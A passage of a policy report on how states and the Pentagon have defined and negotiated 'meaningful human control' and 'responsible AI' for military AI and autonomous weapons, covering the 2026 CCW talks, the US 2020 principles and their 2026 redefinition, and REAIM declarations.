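In "Consensus Without Agreement?", an analysis for EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari found another weak point. The drafts had moved from an "integrated combination" of weapons and components to a "functionally integrated" one, which Sari reads as covering only what a weapon needs to work. A weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so on that reading the station would not have been part of the weapon.

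The adopted text instead refers to components "operating together". In den Bosch told delegates that this meant the same as the earlier wording and avoided terms they might understand differently. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network one sensor may spot a target, another confirm it and a third guide the missile, and the roles may change from one attack to the next. All of these "operate together", so nobody can say in advance which components belong to the weapon. That complicates the legal review of new weapons. It also affects control, since people can hardly keep control of a system whose parts they cannot list.

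### One text, several readings

On the Friday evening, in den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction in which a deadline does not pass while talks continue. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement that Saturday, and The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

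In its statement before the adoption, which is best known for two points about control, Turkey also said that "must" in the text reflects existing obligations and binds each state only as far as that state's own obligations go. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it refused to concede that these rules bind it anyway as customary law. It also read a paragraph on mission parameters as allowing a weapon to act autonomously, for instance to navigate or protect itself, within parameters that a person has authorised beforehand.

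Russia and Austria explained their positions a week later, at the preparatory meeting for the review conference. The table lists these positions alongside those of Turkey and Human Rights Watch.

| | What the text means for control | What should become of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | It sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control | It should remain a record of common ground and not become the basis for a treaty |
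| Russia | Human control helps to ensure compliance with IHL, and each state chooses its forms and methods | The review conference should endorse it and continue discussions, without new bans or restrictions |
| Austria | Humans must always remain in control, and states need legal clarity in place of national interpretations | It should serve as the basis for negotiating a protocol |
| Human Rights Watch | Compliance with the law requires human control and judgment | It should serve as the basis for negotiating a treaty |

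Austria was also the most openly disappointed state. It told the United Nations meeting that the result was "quite below our expectations" and complained of fundamental changes a few delegations had introduced at the last minute. Britain "warmly" welcomed the same report, and China welcomed it too. During the final week, a British delegate had remarked on the draft's "careful language" and expected lawyers and engineers elsewhere to discuss what its principles mean.

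Turkey's statement does not change the report's text, and no other state has to accept it. But if a negotiator later claims that Turkey agreed to a new duty of control in 2026, Turkey can point to its statement. The report makes such reservations easy because it leaves the nature of any instrument open and recommends the elements "without prejudice" to later discussions. Without that wording, there might have been no consensus. Turkey called the qualifiers in the recommendations "essential for us to join consensus".

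### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, a request shared by Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots. The ICRC also wanted negotiations in 2027. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve anything the GGE had left open.

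According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report, some of the conference's formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. On the last night, negotiators argued for hours over a few words and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

One of those words was "negotiate", which some delegations objected to, according to the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoeni. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports his remark and gives the replacement as "develop". Anews quotes both Thoeni and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as speaking of a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. RTS broadcasts in French, so the difference may come only from translation.

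In UN diplomacy, a mandate to "elaborate" a text can lead to a binding treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention against cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. But that mandate specified a convention, whereas the CCW's specifies only an "instrument", which could be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. The ambiguity in the CCW's mandate therefore lies more in "instrument" than in "elaborate". A state that rejected the word "negotiate" presumably did so because it suggests that a treaty will follow.

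The new mandate is a step forward because the GGE may now write the instrument itself, whereas the previous mandate was to formulate "elements of an instrument". Nakamitsu called it a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", according to Yeni Şafak. InfoCom writes that a diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

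Resolutions on autonomous weapons have passed easily in New York, where a majority is enough. More than 160 states backed the 2023 resolution, according to Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow*. The UN General Assembly record shows that one delegation objected in the debate that the draft was "one-sidedly and unjustifiably focused" on the risks of these weapons. The 2024 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, which 166 states supported, partly addressed such criticism. Its preamble recognises that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances. The resolution also reaffirms that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with IHL, which adds no new legal obligation.

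In November 2025, 156 states backed a new resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and votes before the full Assembly. Stop Killer Robots (2025) was disappointed with the text, calling it a "modest approach" that tried to support the GGE without prejudging its outcome. The votes are therefore a poor measure of support for a treaty. In September 2025, 42 states declared in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, while far more were voting for the resolutions. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, more than half.

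The First Committee's vote in October 2026 came closer to the real dispute, with 163 states approving a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call "to negotiate an instrument", as Anews reports. The resolution did not settle whether the instrument should be binding. In Geneva the following month, only about 100 states asked for binding rules. The CCW's consensus rule applied there, and the verb "negotiate" was dropped before the week ended.

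## How did "responsible AI" become a military term?

In September 2026, states removed the words "traceability" and "reliability" from the Geneva text. Both had been part of Pentagon policy since February 2020. They belong to the vocabulary of "responsible AI", which originated in civilian research and the technology industry. "Responsible AI" is mostly a term defence ministries use to describe their own conduct, whereas campaigners devised "meaningful human control" as a demand on armed forces.

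### From civilian policy to Project Maven

In the 2010s the European Commission promoted "responsible research and innovation", the idea that researchers and companies should consider a technology's effects on society while they can still change its design. Technology companies then began to publish similar principles for AI. *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* describes two of the problems behind this movement. Software trained on biased data had discriminated against people, and people lost trust in software that could not explain its output, so they did not use it even where it might have helped. The second problem also matters to armies, since soldiers may ignore a tool they don't trust.

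A protest at Google made the subject urgent for the Pentagon. Project Maven was an early military programme that used AI to identify suspected militants, possibly for drone strikes. Klare (2019) reports in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* that some 4,000 Google employees signed a petition in 2018 asking the company to leave the project. Google announced it would not renew the contract and promised never to develop AI for weapons or other technologies meant mainly to injure people.

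Defense Secretary Jim Mattis then asked the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company, to propose ethical principles. Klare thinks the Pentagon feared further refusals from engineers it needed, and that it was also responding to the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Other evidence supports the first part of that explanation. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) reported that the guidance was meant partly to reassure the public and potential partners in Silicon Valley. *A Crash Course for the Warfighter on Responsible AI*, a later blog post for soldiers from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), was blunter. It warned that the private sector "has made it pretty clear they won't work with us" if the department does not develop AI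 responsibly.

The Defense Innovation Board itself gave a more technical reason in its *AI Principles*. It called practical applications of AI "often brittle" and urged the department to discuss norms long before an incident occurred. The two reasons could both be true, since a department may want willing engineers as well as reliable software.

During its 15-month study, the Board held public sessions at two universities, consulted more than a hundred experts and tested its principles on realistic scenarios. It also looked at other organisations' published principles and observed that many had "generated more questions than answers" about the limits on using AI. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* noted that the Board's own proposal of October 2019 was non-binding.

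### Five principles

Mattis's successor, Mark Esper, adopted an edited version on 24 February 2020. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* gives the wording. The principles apply to all the department's AI, in and out of combat, so they contain little detail about particular jobs. The right-hand column below applies them to an imaginary tool that looks for military vehicles in drone footage.

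| Principle | What it requires | What an engineer or commander would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | The commander cannot blame the software for a decision to strike, and each stage needs somebody in charge |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | The engineer compares error rates across regions and types of vehicle, and collects more footage where the tool does badly |
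| Traceable | Relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with methods and data sources that others can audit | The engineer records which footage trained the tool, and the commander learns what its confidence score means |
| Reliable | Each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and undergoes testing within them throughout its life | The engineer states that the tool is for deserts in daylight, and a commander who wants it for forests asks for new tests first |
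| Governable | The system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and somebody or something can switch it off | The engineer builds in a warning and an off switch, and the commander uses the switch if the tool starts marking ambulances |

The Board's first principle said that human beings should remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and "outcomes" of AI systems. Esper's department removed "outcomes", which was its most important change. If a team developed the vehicle tool carefully and an officer used it carefully, but aircraft still bombed a school bus, somebody would be responsible for the bombing under the Board's wording. Under the adopted wording, the team and the officer could argue that they were responsible for the development and the use, and that they had done both properly.

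The principle on switching systems off also lost some detail. Klare reports that some Board members thought an early version left too much to chance, so the Board specified "human or automated disengagement". The department removed those words, so it is again unclear whether a person must be able to stop the system. The department also weakened the principle on bias by changing "avoid" to "minimize", though this is arguably realistic, because engineers can rarely remove every bias from their data.

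The department strengthened the principle on traceability. The Board had asked only that technical experts understand a system, but the department extended this to "relevant personnel", which can include the officer who acts on the system's output.

### From "ethical" to "responsible"

In 2020 the US Department of Defense called its five AI principles "ethical", and "responsible" was the name of one of them. In May 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued a memorandum on "Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence", and "responsible" became the name for the whole set. This is slightly confusing, because the word still also referred to one of the principles.

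According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, the memorandum called for "responsible behavior, processes, and outcomes". This brought back the word "outcomes" in a different sense, because a responsible outcome is presumably a good one, and the phrase does not imply that anyone has to answer for a bad one.

Hicks signed a 47-page implementation plan in June 2022. According to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022), it was meant to apply the principles throughout a system's design, development and use. The six headings in DSIAC's *U.S. Department of Defense Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* mostly concern management, such as governance, the workforce, buying AI products and checking requirements. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, *DoD RAI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022), reproduce the plan's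 definition of responsible AI. The definition covers how the department must design, build, field and use AI, and describes responsible AI as "a journey to trust".

Engineers and buyers still needed to know what the words meant in practice. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, a paper from CSET at Georgetown University, said that the five principles "are not sufficient" to guide everything from development to operations, and that standardising the definitions was a basic task. The vocabulary had civilian origins, and the paper proposed that the Pentagon take all but two of its terms from a draft framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also a civilian agency.

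America's allies wrote similar lists of principles. NATO's six, adopted in October 2021, resemble the American five, but they begin with lawfulness and pair traceability with explainability. Britain's June 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires accountability for the outcomes of AI systems, which the Pentagon had dropped from its principles. It also requires clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life, so it combines the language of human control with that of responsible AI, which the Americans kept apart. The United States later issued a political declaration for other states to endorse, which "builds on" the Pentagon's principles, according to a statement carried by the 315th Airlift Wing.

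### Four meanings and one tool

The word "responsible" has at least four meanings in these documents. It can mean that a person answers for the outcome, as the Board proposed and Britain requires. It can mean that the developers worked carefully, its main meaning in the 2022 plan. It can also mean that the system behaves dependably, or that the people using it obey the law.

A tool can meet one of these standards and fail another. When the Pentagon adopted its principles, Fox 5 NY's *DOD adopts 'ethical principles' for Artificial Intelligence* gave the example of software that scans aerial images for targets. A hypothetical tool of this kind, built to find rocket launchers, might mark 95 of every 100 launchers in tests and wrongly mark one in every 100 other vehicles. If its developers have documented their data and tested it thoroughly, and it performs in the field exactly as it did in the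 tests, then the work was careful and the tool is dependable.

An army now runs the tool over a region with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. It correctly marks 95 of the launchers, but it also marks 99 of the other 9,900 vehicles, so just over half of the 194 vehicles it marks are not launchers. A commander who bombed every marked vehicle without further checks would break the duty to verify targets, and the attacks would be unlawful even though the tool had met its specification.

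Another army buys a cheaper tool from a contractor who kept no record of the training images. An analyst checks every mark against fresh footage before anyone orders a strike, so the use is lawful, but the development was still careless. If the tool starts to miss launchers after the first snow, nobody will be able to find out whether the training images included snow.

If a general in either army signed a statement accepting responsibility for every strike, that would settle who answers for the dead, but it would not make the tool more accurate. The reverse can also happen. In the school bus case, everyone was careful and obeyed the law, but perhaps nobody has to answer for the deaths.

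### The redefinition of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum setting out a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). It includes a paragraph headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", with the subtitle "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes this memorandum and two related ones of the same date.

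In that paragraph Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses". He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. They had 180 days, until 8 July, to add standard "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services, which would prevent suppliers that accept it from forbidding uses the law allows.

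The paragraph clarifies what the department will buy but does not define responsible AI. According to Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said in a speech on 12 January that responsible AI now meant "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department.

Hegseth's definition clearly keeps one of the four meanings, lawfulness. "Objectively truthful" is a kind of dependability, though it suits a chatbot better than a tool that marks launchers. The definition omits careful development and a person who answers for the outcome.

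Hegseth also announced that "gone are the days of equitable AI", which he associated with diversity programmes and social justice. But according to Klare, the 2020 principle responded to worries that protesters at Google had raised about bias in software that identifies targets. A tool that mistakes farm lorries for launchers more often in one region than another is biased in this sense, and correcting the bias makes it more accurate. Under Hegseth's definition, an engineer could still defend that work as a matter of truthfulness, but probably not as equity.

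If any lawful use counts as "responsible", the word adds nothing to the law. The 2020 announcement described existing law as an enduring foundation, but said that AI "raises new ethical ambiguities and risks", which the principles were meant to address. The law of war also sets no maximum error rate for a tool that marks launchers, so it cannot replace a test standard.

A reasonable argument for the contract clause is that a company can change its terms of service without asking voters or Congress, and that a commander should not discover halfway through a lawful mission that a supplier forbids it. This argument concerns who should set limits on military AI, and does not show that the law already contains all the limits an army needs.

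Other parts of the memorandum may matter more in practice than the paragraph on "responsible AI". Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where "blockers" were to be eliminated, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. He wanted new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test each one for military work. He wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A month later, MeriTalk (2026) reported that officials from the armed services said they were struggling to balance speed and safety.

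The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reports that eight companies accepted the new terms, agreeing to "lawful operational use" of their technology in classified settings. One was Google, which had dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025.

### Are the 2020 principles still in force?

The five principles seem to remain formally in force, because no public order has revoked them. Neither Hegseth's memorandum nor the presidential memorandum of June 2026 names them. In June, the White House explicitly rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI, and it could have repealed the 2020 principles just as openly. A compliance website, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), also described them as "not rescinded" at the end of May, though it is not an authoritative source. The Pentagon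 now keeps its 2020 announcement in a "historical collection" with a warning that some of the contents may be outdated, but this web archive label has no legal effect.

The principles' practical authority is weaker. Hegseth told the CDAO to make all existing AI guidance agree with his memorandum, and the White House later ordered the department to bring all relevant policies into line with its own. Officials could rewrite the principles under either order without much publicity. Until they do, a programme manager can probably still cite the traceability principle to demand records from a contractor, but citing the equity principle to delay a tool would contradict the secretary's speech.

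Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) called the principles "conspicuously absent" from the strategy. It also warned of confusion because Hegseth had not rescinded the department's preference for "meaningful human control". The warning is sensible, but the phrase the department actually used was "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Parts of the 2020 list reappear in the presidential memorandum. Trump required testing and reliability, which the memorandum defines as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". Commanders and heads of agencies remain "responsible and accountable", but that passage covers specific obligations, such as avoiding censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance and protecting Americans' civil liberties. If an American aircraft killed a lorry driver abroad because he was wrongly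 marked as a target, other rules would have to determine who was answerable.

### Approval without limits?

Critics of the label argue that it makes military AI sound acceptable without ruling anything out. The Board's own statement that its principles were not designed to "restrict the Department's capabilities" supports this view. Google's 2018 pledge had listed things the company would not build, but none of the Pentagon's five principles prohibits a specific weapon or target. Klare thought the Board sought a middle course that allowed more military AI while reassuring sceptics. When Hicks said that military AI must fit American values, Gizmodo found the phrase reassuring but ambiguous.

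The principles do set some limits, so the criticism goes slightly too far if it means that they set none. A tool with no stated purpose fails the principle on reliability, and a tool that nobody can switch off fails the one on governability. These principles limit how the department builds and uses a system, but they would not rule out any particular kind of autonomous weapon, as long as the engineers built it carefully.

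People who work on responsible AI in the department reply that the label produced real duties. The CDAO wrote in *Responsible AI* that it was putting the principles into practice through policy, tools and training. The Board had also recommended benchmarks that compare AI with human performance, along with closer scrutiny of immature systems and those that could do the most damage.

Some duties similar to the 2020 principles on responsibility and traceability have outlasted Hegseth's redefinition. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 covers programmers who use AI to write military software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, development teams remain "fully accountable" for AI-generated code. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect safety or security, and teams must record which models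 and significant datasets they used. Because the instruction is about writing software, it does not tell a commander how far to trust a tool that marks launchers.

These documents show that officials wrote the duties down, but not how often systems failed a review or were changed because of one. The department does not appear to have published a count of projects that the principles delayed or stopped. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews were demanding or nearly everything passed.

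The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 gives the critics some support. According to NDTV, it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply any. The Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for AI six years earlier, but apparently did not consider them unambiguous enough for choosing targets.

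## What do states agree to when they endorse responsible military AI?

A government that endorses an international text on responsible military AI promises to test its systems, train the people who use them and keep people accountable for the results. It doesn't take on any new legal duty or have to give up any weapons, and nobody outside the government checks whether it keeps the promise. States have endorsed four such texts since February 2023, three from the REAIM summits and one from the United States. The UN General Assembly has also passed non-binding resolutions on the subject since 2024.

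### Three summits and a declaration

The first REAIM summit brought some 2,000 delegates to The Hague in February 2023, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). Governments, companies, universities and campaign groups could all join the resulting "call to action". Its supporters agreed to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" (REAIM, 2023). They also wanted human oversight of AI, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". They warned that adopting AI too late may put an army at a disadvantage, and that adopting it before enough testing may cause accidental harm.

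Fifty-seven governments endorsed the call, including the United States and China, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a law-journal note. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not, and the organisers had not invited Russia.

At the summit, the United States released its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its twelve practices were drawn largely from Pentagon policy, and at first no other government publicly signed it. American diplomats then negotiated new wording with other states. A version with ten measures had 32 endorsers when Vice President Kamala Harris announced them on 1 November 2023, according to Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon adviser,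 had helped develop the declaration. By March 2024 it had 54 endorsers, according to the law firm Akin, in *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). India, Pakistan and Norway, a NATO ally, had still not endorsed it that month, according to Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*.

The negotiations made small but significant changes to the declaration. Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* (2023) reported that the February version called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", the Pentagon's standard. The November version instead calls for "appropriate care" and for training that lets people make "context-informed judgments". It also adds a warning about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. In the passage on software bias, it replaces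 "deliberate steps" with "proactive steps", and "proactive" is the word NATO uses in its principles.

The second summit met in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, and 61 states supported its "Blueprint for Action", according to the South Korean foreign ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). China sent a delegation but did not endorse the text. The blueprint (REAIM, 2024) is firmer about human responsibility than the call to action, stating that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". It is also the only one of the four texts to mention human judgement and control over the use of force, although it asks only for "appropriate measures that relate to" them.

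*Just Security* found the blueprint "light on how to operationalize" its points, and the organisers of the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, set out to correct this. The summit's "Pathways to Action" (REAIM, 2026) calls for auditable records, incident reports, and structured training before anyone uses a system in operations. It encourages each government to appoint something like a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". It also warns that AI's abilities may grow faster than methods of testing it, and in doing so mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which the three earlier texts do not.

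Fewer states endorsed this more practical text. According to Digital Pakistan, 35 of the 85 countries present had endorsed it when the summit closed. The list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later reached 45. It does not include the United States, China, Brazil, India, Israel or Russia. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, called the declaration the first REAIM outcome that neither the United States nor China supported.

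The drop in the number of states signing has at least two possible causes: the promises became more specific, and politics between the United States and its allies had changed by 2026. Specificity alone may not explain the drop, because the practical measures in the Pathways are still voluntary and many resemble measures in the American declaration, which 54 states had endorsed.

### Votes in New York

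Until the UN General Assembly took up military AI as a whole in 2024, states had discussed it in groups outside the UN, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. On 24 December 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to the UN record. The resolution affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and stresses the importance of "responsible application". The United States co-sponsored the draft.

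A year later the United States voted against the next resolution, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). China neither opposed it nor abstained.

The second resolution places few demands on governments. It arranges informal exchanges in Geneva, including a three-day meeting, and requests a factual summary from UNODA. When introducing the text, the Dutch delegate told the United Nations committee that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still developing their national approaches.

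### What a signatory has promised

| Text | Human role | Prohibits any weapon or use? | Who checks compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | People remain responsible and accountable, with human oversight | No | Nobody |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | A responsible human chain of command, appropriate care, and users trained to make informed judgments | No | Each state, which also promises to publish "appropriate information" |
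| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | "Appropriate human involvement", and human control for actions critical to nuclear use | No | Each state, through national oversight |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | Decision-support systems support human judgement and do not replace it | No | Each state, with voluntary sharing of information |
| General Assembly resolutions on military AI, 2024 and 2025 | "Responsible application" under international law | No | Nobody, though states report their views and hold talks |

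The texts do set standards that an army could fail to meet. An army that had endorsed either one would break its commitment if it trained and tested software to find rocket launchers in desert footage and then used it over snow. The Political Declaration calls for "well-defined uses" and for testing within them, and the Pathways limit a system to the uses for which engineers have tested it.

Other states would have trouble finding out, because the army keeps the test records in its own files. Steene and Jenks explain that the declaration's paragraph on auditing is for a state's own defence staff and doesn't suggest that outsiders should see the data or the methods. Each state also decides what counts as "appropriate information" to publish. An accident might expose the problem, but in that case critics could already appeal to the law on verifying targets.

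The four texts also set no maximum error rate, which may be what a commander most wants to know. If the army tests its software over snow and finds that half the vehicles it marks are not launchers, its commanders can't tell from the texts whether they may still use it. Steene and Jenks defend this flexibility by arguing that testing should be stricter where a failure would do more damage. That is sensible, but it leaves each government to decide how strict to be.

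### More than weapons

The main advantage of these texts over the GGE's is that they also apply to an officer who approves targets from a list ranked by software.

Steene and Jenks write that the declaration covers systems "from the battlefield to the boardroom", including software for intelligence, payroll and promotions. Seoul's blueprint lists decision-support systems for combat, along with cyber, electronic and information operations, as areas that may deserve particular attention. UNIDIR notes that after the Assembly's first resolution, the Secretary-General also asked for views on uses "other than lethal autonomous weapons systems".

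This wider scope matches a change in the debate. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), the debate focused on autonomous weapons for a decade, but since 2023 it has expanded to include software for targeting, planning and intelligence, partly because of reported uses in Gaza and Ukraine.

The Pathways address the officer with the ranked list most directly. They call for human involvement appropriate to the situation, and they name training and fatigue among the factors to consider. An army that gave an exhausted officer twenty seconds to approve each strike would struggle to reconcile this with its endorsement. But it could reply that the attack was urgent and the software reliable, since the Pathways also make the operational context and the system's capabilities relevant and set no minimum time for approval.

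Breadth also makes the wording vaguer, because a sentence that must cover both a missile and a payroll program can hardly specify how a person should supervise either one. For example, Steene and Jenks explain that the declaration refers to "unintended" bias because an army may want its promotion software to favour, say, air-defence officers. That qualification makes sense for promotions but is much less obviously useful for software that selects people to attack.

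### The nuclear clause

A commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons use has appeared in some of these texts but not others. It began with a 2022 working paper that France, Britain and the United States wrote for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

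The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order. Software that warns a president of incoming missiles helps inform the decision, so people must be involved in the warning too. But "involvement" could mean very little, since an officer who watches the warning screen is involved even if he cannot tell a real missile from a false alarm. The Arms Control Association notes that experts have identified further risks that such commitments do not fully address.

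The United States put the clause into the first version of its Political Declaration in February 2023, this time as something all states should do, but the November version omitted it. Depp explains that many of the new signatories were reluctant to agree to constrain nuclear weapons because they thought doing so would legitimise them. A government that wants to abolish these weapons may not want to sign a rule on their proper use.

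The Seoul blueprint repeated the clause in almost the same words and added "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", apparently to reassure the governments that had objected in 2023. Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state outside the original three, had made no statement on human control of nuclear weapons as of March 2024, according to Depp. But the *Korea Herald* named it among the blueprint's endorsers in *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a report carried by the portal Daum.

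China did not endorse the blueprint, mainly because of its nuclear language, according to Just Security. Yet in November 2024, two months after Seoul, President Biden and President Xi agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control (RSIS, 2026). Their agreement is narrower than the blueprint's nuclear clause because it does not mention the actions that inform the decision. It would allow a warning system to run without supervision, as long as a person decided whether to fire. This difference may explain why China accepted the agreement but not the blueprint, or China may have preferred to settle a nuclear question directly with the United States.

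The A Coruña text has no nuclear clause. The General Assembly had already demanded, on 1 December 2025, that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Britain and the United States voted against, although they had written the original clause. Russia also voted against.

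These votes do not show that the three states have abandoned their commitment. In 2022 they were describing their own policy, but in 2025 other states were making a demand of them. The resolution also applies human control to whole systems rather than to the critical actions covered by the 2022 wording. A government could think that a person must confirm every missile warning and still object to a rule covering each radio link and computer in the network.

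### Why states stayed out

The United States opposed the Assembly's general resolution on military AI, saying in its *Explanation of vote* that it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It feared that the resolution would be a step towards global governance that would bind American forces and hold back innovation. It also called itself the "gold standard" for military AI and cited the ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020.

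A three-day meeting and a factual summary cannot control any country's army, so the American objection makes sense only as a worry about what might come next. The objection also does not explain why the United States is absent from the A Coruña list, because the delegation had said that it welcomed discussion with other nations "outside the UN", and REAIM is outside the UN.

China, by contrast, recommended working through the UN in 2023, even though it endorsed the call to action in The Hague, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. This preference fits its absence from the last two REAIM texts and its lack of opposition to the Assembly's resolution.

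Some smaller powers had other reasons to hesitate in A Coruña. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* adds that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". Every army might be safer if all of them restrained their use of AI, but each fears losing out if its enemies don't do the same, and a promise that nobody can check does little to remove that fear.

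### A substitute for a treaty?

Campaigners for a treaty criticized the American declaration on the day it appeared. An official of Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and said it was an attempt to undermine work on a treaty. Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic contrasted this kind of declaration with the view of more than 70 countries that new binding rules were necessary and achievable.

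The first part of their complaint is that "responsible" use takes for granted that armies should use AI. The wording supports this, since the declaration states that military AI "can and should" enhance international security, and the Seoul text adds that efforts to make AI responsible should not hamper research and development. The assumption is harmless for payroll software, but it matters for weapons that select people to kill. Many governments want to discuss whether armies may use such weapons at all, while a list of good practices only addresses how to use them.

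The evidence is weaker for the other claim, that the declarations draw effort away from a treaty. Austria and Chile had proposed treaty negotiations in 2018, and both endorsed the A Coruña text. Austria also agreed to help chair the working groups set up under the American declaration while it continued to press for a protocol in Geneva. These governments evidently thought they could support the declarations and still pursue a treaty. However, a declaration gives a government that opposes a treaty a convenient answer to the charge that it is doing nothing.

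Supporters of the declarations reply that states which refuse a treaty will at least discuss how they build and use AI. This looked convincing in March 2024, when the United States brought together 161 participants from 60 countries to plan work on its declaration. Even then, Depp wrote that talking only to governments that already agree "does little to change behavior".

The reply has become harder to defend since the United States stayed out of the A Coruña text. In September 2026, the United States joined the consensus on autonomous weapons at the CCW in Geneva, a forum that can produce a treaty. One difference is that the CCW's consensus rule gives every state a veto, which neither the summits nor the General Assembly offers. A government worried about outside control may value a veto more than a promise that the text is voluntary.

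## What have the terms changed in the buying and use of weapons?

A term has constrained an army if someone was refused something, or had to do something, because of it. If a ministry refuses to buy a munition until engineers add an abort function, and gives "human control" as its reason, the term has constrained both the ministry and the manufacturer. But if a general calls off a strike because a lawyer warns that too many civilians would die, the constraint comes from the rule of proportionality, which would have applied even if nobody had coined "meaningful human control" or "responsible AI".

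A person's approval can involve a lot or very little, as the examples of air-defence crews, Israeli targeting in Gaza and the American conflict with Iran show. When one supplier, the AI company Anthropic, insisted on a limit, it ended up in a dispute with the Pentagon.

### Air-defence crews

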